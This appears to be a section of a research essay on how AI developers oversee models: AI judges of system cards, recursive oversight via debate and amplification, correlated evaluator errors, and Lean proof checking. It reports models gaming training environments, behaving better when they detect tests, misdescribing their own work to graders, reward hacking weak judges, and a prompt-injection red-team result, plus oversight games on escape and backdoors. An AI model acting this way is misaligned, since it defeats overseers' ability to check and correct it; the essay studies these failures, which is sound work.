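By September 2026, a single model was doing even more of the assessment work. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards as investigators. Mythos 5 also judged the transcripts and reviewed the draft assessment. The experts read "hundreds of transcripts" by hand, alongside extensive model-assisted review.

Mythos 5 reported that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data, but it had reservations about what the draft card left out. Anthropic had internally grouped one reported incident with two similar observations that the card mentioned only in aggregate, and the list of the audit's blind spots omitted some that staff had identified. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's permission to describe the two observations and that it considered both less concerning than the reported incident. It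 said the missing blind spots mainly involved behaviour too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations.

Without the review, readers would probably not have known about the two observations. Oddly, the AI reviewer disclosed more than the text it reviewed did, but readers could see this only because Anthropic chose to publish what the reviewer wrote.

People made some of the most important discoveries. Early in Mythos 5.1's training, a manual review found that some training environments for computer use were rewarding destructive actions. A later audit found that about half of those environments either encouraged cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic removed them from future training until it could improve them. The company had checked the environments in advance, but partly with older models that were not capable enough to find the flaws. It has since found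 that older models catch more flaws when given much more computation and better instructions.

Outsiders also caught problems that internal tests had missed. Anthropic wrote that external evaluators had discovered its recent incidents, including one in which a model read files outside its test environment. It also listed seven possible blind spots in its automated audit. For example, most of the audit's investigations are in English, and few cover very long tasks or several AI agents working together.

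According to cheema, an AI investigator reviewed each Mythos 5.2 audit transcript using tools for reading the model's internal workings, and an AI judge scored the results. This process produced the 43% figure for test awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A person can hardly check that figure by reading the transcripts, because the evidence is in the model's internals.

People still make the final decision, often without a clear test result to rely on. Anthropic had set test scores in advance below which it would rule out a model's ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an independent commentary on the later system card, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the assessment of risk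 thresholds as "a function of vibes". He considers the decisions mostly good, but disputes the one about automated research for Mythos 5.2.

Impressions may be a better source than Mowshowitz's phrase suggests, because employees who use a model every day see behaviour that no investigator set up and no judge summarised. Before the release of Opus 4.8, users inside and outside Anthropic complained that it was overconfident, stopped work too early and sometimes told them to go to bed. Anthropic admitted that some of this feedback did not fit its quantitative results, although it saw no important contradiction. Casual use is a poor way to find rare dangers, but it is one of the few checks in which people see a model's behaviour without another Claude model processing it first.

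### Agreement within one family

Critics have two main objections to these arrangements. One, from the LessWrong post on the Opus 4.8 card, is that evaluators from a single model family may share assumptions. The experiments on similar models give this objection some support.

Anthropic did compare its two investigators for Opus 4.8. They generally agreed, and switching from one to the other would not have reversed any significant difference between two tested models. This is useful evidence that the results did not depend on one investigator's quirks, but weak evidence against a shared blind spot, since both investigators were Claude models.

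Comparing models with each other does not solve the problem either. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 card that audit scores are useful mainly for such comparisons, because their absolute values are often hard to interpret. Suppose two Claude models lie in 4% and 2% of conversations, and the judge misses half of all lies. The judge will report 2% and 1%, so the ranking is right, but both models appear to lie half as often as they do. If the judge misses one kind of lie altogether, both models will score zero on it, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

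A judge from another company would be a better test. OpenAI and Anthropic set a precedent with a pilot exercise, published in August 2025, in which each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. People with different tools and a competing product therefore examined OpenAI's models. However, the exercise covered models already on the market, so it could not have stopped a release.

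Anthropic does use some outsiders before release. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, both examined Opus 4.8, and METR evaluated Mythos 5.2. But they ran few tests compared with an audit that had thousands of investigations, and they could have missed a fault that Claude models share but rarely show.

### Testing until the model passes

The second objection is that a test loses its independence when a developer keeps changing a model until it passes. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 continuously during post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. This lets staff correct problems before release, but each correction reduces the test's value as evidence.

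Selection alone can produce a misleading result. Suppose that a developer has ten equally safe versions of a model, and that a test measures their safety with some random error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations of the error too high. The developer who releases that version has a better score and a model no safer than the other nine. (Anthropic does not describe choosing versions in this way, but a developer who repeatedly adjusts training in response to a test runs a similar risk.)

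Anthropic answers that its evaluations use different tooling, prompts and detailed scenarios from training, and that many cover behaviour that training does not directly target. This should keep the model from memorising the tests. It does not fully separate testing from training, because the people who read the results can still change the training. For example, after finding the faulty computer-use environments, Anthropic added new ones designed to discourage cheating. That was sensible, but it also means that a later test for the same kind of cheating will be closer to what the model has seen in training.

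The Opus 4.8 card gives an example of how misleading an old test can be. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all the attacks in Anthropic's existing automated test for web browsing. Anthropic then had professional attackers look for new weaknesses in more complex web environments. When the model reasoned before answering, at least one attack succeeded in 63% of the 129 new scenarios without the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, and in 4% with them.

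The new test was harder as well as newer, so the difference isn't all due to the model having outgrown the old one. But someone who had seen only the old result would have thought the model almost immune. Professional attackers found the weaknesses. They had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, so the new test may have understated weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

There is also some evidence that recent models behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models cheated in an environment designed to tempt them. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

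One would expect this pattern from a model tuned to its tests, but there are other explanations. A model that understands its situation better might change its behaviour without any such tuning, and it might read the added line as a hint that cheating is unwelcome. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Without the added line, Fable 5.2 still cheated less than its predecessor, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

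This is a reason to keep some tests in reserve, though developers should still fix the faults that tests find. A developer could ask outsiders to write scenarios that the training staff do not see until the final version is ready. If the model failed and the developer retrained it, the outsiders would have to write new scenarios. That would be slow and expensive, which is perhaps why developers prefer to reuse the tests they have.

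### Could people do the reading themselves?

Anthropic has a strong reply to critics who want people to do the work instead of AI. If its experts read 1,000 transcripts in 100 hours, they averaged six minutes on each. At that pace, one person working full-time would need 30,000 hours, or about 15 years, to read 300,000 training transcripts.

Reading a random sample would not be enough either. If a behaviour occurs in a share q of transcripts, the chance that n randomly chosen transcripts contain no example of it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Opus 4.8's speculation about graders occurred in about 0.1% of training attempts, so a sample of 1,000 would have missed it about 37% of the time. A sample of the same size would miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts about 90% of the time. An AI that reads every transcript has a much better chance of finding such cases, even if it makes many mistakes.

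People are well placed to correct only the false alarms among those mistakes. A researcher who opens a harmless transcript that an AI summariser has flagged will see that nothing is wrong, but probably nobody will open a harmful transcript that the summariser has missed.

Researchers can estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the AI did not flag. If they read 1,000 and all are harmless, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts are harmful. In a set of 300,000, that could still mean up to 900 harmful ones. The bound is loose, but it comes from people's own reading of what the AI passed over. Anthropic's experts chose their transcripts "by a variety of means", so how much they can learn about missed cases depends heavily on how many they drew at random from the unflagged ones.

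A second reply is that outsiders know about these weaknesses largely because Anthropic disclosed them. It did not have to publish an AI reviewer's criticisms. If critics use every disclosure only to attack the company that made it, companies will learn to disclose less.

This is a fair point about incentives, but the disclosures are partly required. Anthropic has a compliance framework for legal regimes that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its own policy also requires it to publish a risk analysis for any model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But probably none of these rules would force a company to reveal that a model had debugged its own tests, and such a disclosure, though welcome, would not make a weak test stronger.

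### What relying on AI does to reviewers

Even a researcher who opens the right transcript may be misled by the model's account of what it did. When peralice skimmed runs of Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations made the grader seem wrong. A closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed its solutions. This is a single anecdote, but the reviewer was specifically looking for cheating.

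Wen and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in the experiments reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people approve of, made the answers more convincing but not more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems. The time limits are close to the six minutes per transcript in the calculation above. Safety researchers are more expert than the people in the study and can spend longer on a suspicious case, but not on every transcript.

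Reviewers may also lose skills that they no longer practise. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

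The study was observational, so another change at the centres may have caused the decline. Reading transcripts is also very different from examining a colon. But the doctors were experienced specialists, and the decline appeared within months. A safety team that mostly reads summaries could similarly get worse at spotting odd behaviour, and would find this hard to notice because the summaries would still look complete.

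The amount of code that people have to review is growing too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with the help of AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

That is more encouraging than the title suggests, but it may not carry over to the code that runs safety tests. A team usually reverses a change after somebody notices that it has broken something. Users tend to complain about faults in a product, but a fault in a safety test can raise the model's score, and a team under pressure to release has little reason to look for it.

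## Can a chain of overseers reach systems stronger than people?

People who cannot read everything a model writes can ask another model to read it for them. They must then trust the second model or find something else to check it. If every overseer needs an overseer, the chain continues forever, loops back to an earlier overseer, or stops at one that people trust without a check.

Anthropic already uses a short chain when it has Mythos 5 judge Mythos 5.1. Some researchers hope that longer chains could keep people in control of systems far more capable than people are. In *recursive oversight*, each model that people have checked helps them check the next, stronger one.

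### Hurwicz's answer to Juvenal

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up Juvenal's question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He granted that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available" but denied that this makes enforcement hopeless.

A chain of overseers can end with someone trustworthy, whom Hurwicz calls an intervenor. Intervenors have ethical standards that rule out corruption, and enough power, money or respect to discourage it in others. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard, which in effect assumes that all guardians are intervenors. Hurwicz thought intervenors existed but were rare, and gave some judges as an example.

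A chain of overseers can also form a circle. Police guard the citizens, officials supervise the police, and the citizens can vote the officials out. Hurwicz also imagines three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. The guards need not be especially virtuous if honesty is in their interest. In one of his examples, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Unelected senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation that also advanced their own careers.

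The circle works only if each guard does better by keeping the rules than by breaking them, and that depends on what the other guards do. Hurwicz notes that a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in staying honest when everyone else cheats. If all three guards have agreed to split the treasure, one who has second thoughts will lose a share and have nobody to report to. The guards must also be able to detect violations, which Hurwicz assumes they can in this example.

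Voters can act on a bribe once it is exposed, because they know what is wrong with it. But a person may be unable to tell a sound drug design from a subtly faulty one, even after seeing the whole design. Incentives that make a guardian willing to report faults cannot give it the ability to notice them. Three proposals from 2018 are attempts to provide that ability.

### Amplification, reward modelling and debate

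*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced *iterated amplification*. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone, breaks it into subquestions, puts them to copies of a model, and combines the replies into an answer. The developer then trains the model to give that answer directly. This makes the model a slightly better assistant, so the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model behaves roughly like an enormous team of copies of the person.

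The person at the base decides which subquestions to ask and how to interpret the replies. According to Christiano and colleagues, these decisions give the whole process its goal, because there is no outside measure of a good answer. But the person's part can become very small. A second model learns to imitate the person's decisions and generates the training data, which saves labour. A capable enough model might eventually choose the subquestions too.

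Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers, so the loop can be stable without them. But a hand-written algorithm broke up the problems in place of a person, so the tests did not show whether people can break up real problems, as the researchers acknowledge.

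A later variant adds a check on the model as it changes. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the overseer is a person who uses the model to help inspect that same model, which ties the overseer very closely to the system being overseen.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which people evaluate results instead of building up answers. They first train a simple agent by rating its work. Each agent then helps them rate the work of the next, more capable one. To judge a novel, for example, a person might rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the spelling and trace how the characters develop. The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it.

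Here the person still gives the final rating and decides which aspects of the work to evaluate. If nobody thinks to check whether the novel is plagiarised, the agent can learn to plagiarise. Leike and colleagues expected the person to do a smaller share of the evaluation at each step and leave more details to the assistants. They left open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next.

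Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in the same year. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person decides which one won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. The debaters trace the dispute to a single step, and then to which version of a library is in use. The person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

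Chess shows why this might work in principle. Nobody can search every line of play to learn whether White can force a win from a given position. But if two perfect players play the position out, anyone who knows the rules can see who won. In the original theory, the judge can solve only problems that take a manageable amount of time (the class P), while the debaters can solve any problem that needs a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE), as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, in theory, the judge needs to inspect very few bits of the transcript.

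In a debate, the person judges one small claim at the bottom of the argument. This is easy when the claim is about the version of a software library, and much harder when it is about whether an essay is fair. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human verification as necessary for such fuzzy tasks, so debate reduces how much human judgment is needed but does not replace it.

### Many small steps or one large one

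Errors compound along a chain. If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To keep the whole chain at 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

That seems to favour a chain with as few steps as possible, but an overseer has a better chance against a system only slightly stronger than itself. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) works out when taking more, smaller steps is worth the extra risk.

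They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model has an Elo rating in each role, like a chess player's rating. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general capability, and level off once the model plays as well as possible. Models that wrote programs for a simple counting game followed this pattern fairly well. For the oversight games in which they saw no levelling off, they fitted a straight line.

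For a chain of n steps, they divide the gap in general capability into n equal parts. The starting Guard oversees a model one part stronger, that model becomes the Guard for the next, and every step must succeed. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general capability in both roles. Let D be the total gap, and let L be the Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal general capability. The Houdini's advantage at each step is then D/n − L, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

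[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − L)/400))]ⁿ

With D at 800 points and L at 600, the results are:

| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −200 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 400 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 500 | 95% | 65% |

Four steps are best here. The Guard's lead cannot exceed 600 points however small the steps are, so each step after the fourth adds about a 3% chance of failure and gains little.

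A chain of overseers can spread an advantage they already have across several steps, but it cannot create one, so these results depend on the Guard's lead at equal capability, L. If L were zero, one step would succeed about 1% of the time and four steps 0.3%.

Engels and colleagues measured the ratings in four games. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard tries to find it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a simulated company while a monitor tries to stop it. For a system 400 points above the first Guard, the best chain succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

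These results are poor, including the one for Debate, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. A gap of 400 points is not enormous, since by the Elo formula the weaker model would still win 9% of direct contests.

But the results are weak evidence about today's systems. The models date from 2025 or earlier and were prompted to misbehave. The researchers also tested only single steps of the chain and calculated the rest, assuming the steps were independent. The differences between the games are more useful. In Debate, greater capability helped judges but not debaters. In Backdoor Code, general capability helped attackers more than Guards, though mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. So a developer could look for forms of oversight in which capability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen.

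### What prover-estimator debate proves

Theorists have tried to design debate rules that give overseers such an advantage. The original rules had a serious weakness, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater breaks a question into parts so that one part is false but neither side can find out which.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example with prime numbers. Two debaters consider a huge number that is the product of two primes, and a fast test tells both of them that it is not prime. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these ranges does contain a factor. But to show which one, the opponent would have to find a factor, and this is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty. The dishonest debater therefore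 wins, even though both debaters know that the number is not prime.

In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover breaks its claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, which the prover breaks down in turn. The estimator's next set of probabilities settles each bet except the last, which human judgment settles.

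Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, nobody can tell which, and the estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The prover can gain on average only if it has information that the estimator's probabilities leave out.

The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels in the argument, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. (This ρ has nothing to do with the correlation in the joint-miss formula.) An honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, there is also an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

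(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. If η is small enough, a prover can reach the honest payoff only by answering nearly every question correctly. Developers could then tell from the payoff whether training had worked.

The prover must be able to answer every subquestion in a suitable argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared, and ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of q steps is wrong has a ρ of q, so the protocol rejects long and delicate arguments even when they are correct.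 This makes the protocol less useful but keeps it safe.

The amount of computation required could also be a problem. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. With ρ at 4 and five levels, the honest payoff is only 1/4,096, and η has to be smaller still. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had to correct the theorem, because an earlier version defined stability incorrectly. Three of them found and fixed the error.

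The proof improves on the original rules because a liar can no longer win just by making an argument hard to follow. But it assumes that the human judgment of the last claim is correct. If people judge such claims wrongly in some systematic way, the protocol will reward a prover for exploiting the error.

### How good is the judgment at the base?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In their first experiment, 192 participants answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from an OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71% after they talked to the model. The model alone scored 75%, so adding people slightly lowered accuracy.

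Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much as in a short debate. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers saw the model's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes checking each answer online. Half also received a list of questions to research, which the model had written. The list did not help, as this group scored 73% and the others 74%. Ten people who worked without any AI also averaged 73%, and two of them beat everyone in the main experiment.

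After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group paid $15 for each correct answer. They had apparently treated evidence for part of the answer as evidence for all of it. A safety reviewer who expects a model to be trustworthy could easily make the same mistake.

Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023 and simple forms of assistance, so the study provides little evidence about a full debate. It still casts some doubt on the encouraging trend that Engels and colleagues found for judges. The questions in their Debate game stayed equally hard throughout, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

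Tests with newer models are more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. In the main experiment, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single expert model argued for one answer.

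Debate can overcome some of the bias that people bring to it. But with two options, 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a chain of overseers that started there would be unreliable.

Debate helped weaker AI judges less consistently. When Carro and colleagues did not assign the judges a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

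Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the cause of such mixed results. One model solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its answer, with or without a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In the other two pairs, it made no difference.

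The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judge checked much less once it had heard from a critic, and took the criticism on trust. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result makes sense, because a judge that does not check the critic is still relying on an unchecked source.

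Oversight also has to keep working when a model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

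The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself, so a weak judge can train a model to become better than the judge. This is probably the best evidence so far that an overseer in the chain can oversee a system stronger than itself. In early runs, however, the critic learned to sway the judge with long criticisms, and it won almost every debate until Kenton and colleagues limited their length.

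### What each link adds

Iterated amplification mostly passes on the judgment of the person it starts with. Copies of that person can do far more work than one person, but they have the same blind spots, so if the person never thinks to ask about a drug's side effects, a thousand copies won't ask either.

A critic can also provide new evidence. If it finds an input that makes a program fail, the judge can run the program and confirm the failure, though whether the failure matters still depends on the person's standards. This is a good reason to prefer debate wherever a judge can confirm the criticism, and it may explain why the clearest gains for AI judges have come in code, logic and mathematics.

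A link in the chain finds less new evidence if it makes the same errors as its neighbours. In the experiments by Carro, Elasky and Kenton and their colleagues, a single model played both debaters. This still helped, but a model criticising its own arguments is likely to overlook many of the errors it made when writing them.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. On one benchmark, juries of a single kind of Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. If two links each miss 10% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the joint-miss formula gives 9.6% that get past both, so the second link catches almost nothing the first missed. Juries of MiniMax models had lower correlations, 0.66 to 0.71, but about 7% of faults would still get past both links.

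Different kinds of judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a cheaper kind of judge, called Jev, with several language models. In 82 of 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was wrong in the same way. In some of these cases, the answer key may be wrong rather than the verdicts. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a new link in the chain is independent because it works differently.

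Errors that an overseer shares with the system it checks make it less likely to catch that system's mistakes, which lowers the 95% in the earlier example. Errors shared between steps can raise the chain's overall success rate. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time and always fail together, the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time, instead of the 77% expected if they failed independently. But when such a chain fails, every link has the same fault, so no later check will reveal it.

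The question that Leike and colleagues left open, whether errors accumulate, can be put in a simple model. Let e be a model's error rate. Suppose each step adds new errors at a rate b and passes on the previous model's errors multiplied by a factor a:

e(next) = a·e + b

With b at 2% and a at 0.5, the error rate never rises above 4%, however long the chain is. With a at 1.2, it reaches about 15% after five steps and 52% after ten. A chain can therefore be safe with imperfect links, as long as each step reduces the errors it inherits.

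Judgment or evidence that did not come up through the chain keeps a below 1. In recursive reward modelling, people are supposed to give feedback at every level and could correct an error halfway up, though this is harder if they see only what the previous model shows them. When Anthropic's older models passed faulty training environments for Mythos 5.1, a manual review caught the problem. A test that runs the code, or a program that checks a proof, could also catch errors at a level where people can no longer follow the work.

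## Are there checks that do not depend on the thing checked?

A proof checker is probably the closest thing to an outside judge. It is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules of logic. Until recently, people had to write such proofs by hand. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's models wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, so probably nobody will ever read all of it.

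### How a kernel accepts or rejects a proof

Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular of these systems among mathematicians. People and AI models can search for a proof by any method, but they must then give a complete proof to Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks it.

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose someone gives the kernel such a function, f, applied to an object x. The kernel works out what x proves. If x proves A, then f(x) proves B; otherwise, the kernel rejects the step.

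*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, describes how the kernel checks a file one declaration at a time. For each theorem, the kernel works out what the proof proves and compares the result with the theorem's statement. The two must be equal under the rules of Lean's logic, which allow for calculation, so 2 + 2 counts as equal to 4.

A proof assistant's kernel gives the same verdict on a file whether a professor, a language model or a fraud wrote it. An AI judge may have learned the same mistakes as the model it scores, and a persuasive argument may sway it, but a kernel has no training data and persuasive wording does not affect its verdict. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so a small program can check the work of a far more capable system.

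### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published only Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

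The next day, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file, and several checkers in different programming languages had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports on one set of checks from the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel called nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind them and found no errors.

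Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude had also written con-leche, another of the checkers that accepted the proof, under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Claude's double role would be a serious problem in most audits, but it matters much less here because anyone can rerun the checks without Claude, and checkers that Claude did not write also accepted the proof.

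### When the checker is wrong

A kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced this to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda checked that part, but its old version had a different bug, and the proof put an expression there that this version would accept. The developers had already fixed nanoda's bug, and they fixed the official kernel within an hour of the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

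Lean4lean's failure is an ordinary case of correlated errors with a shared cause. Nanoda's failure is more worrying because its bug was unrelated to Lean's. The joint-miss formula gives the chance that a typical fault gets past two checks, but a capable model can search for the rare fault that gets past both. Two checkers with uncorrelated errors therefore protect less against deliberate cheating than against honest mistakes.

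Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, so he wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. His checker, con-leche, has such a proof, which Lean's official kernel has checked. Its users must still trust the compiler that turns its code into a working program. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The two languages' compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

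### Does the formal statement mean what it should?

Even a perfect kernel would establish only that a proof proves a certain formal statement. Someone must still decide whether that statement is the one people care about. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, makes this point and also says that unreviewed AI-generated proofs need the strictest checks, as malicious proofs do.

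The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the author excluded zero but wrote "n is greater than 3", the theorem would leave out cubes, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of this weaker theorem.

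Buzzard recommends asking four questions about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three. For example, two tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate copy of the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. But people who understand both the formal and informal statements must judge whether they match. That was easy in this case because the formal statement was part of Mathlib and experts had carefully vetted it.

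It is much harder to check the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in October 2026. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thought by far the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proved it.

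A successful proof is some evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a proof would not reveal a definition that made the theorem too weak. This check also relies on the AI's proof to show that the AI understood the question.

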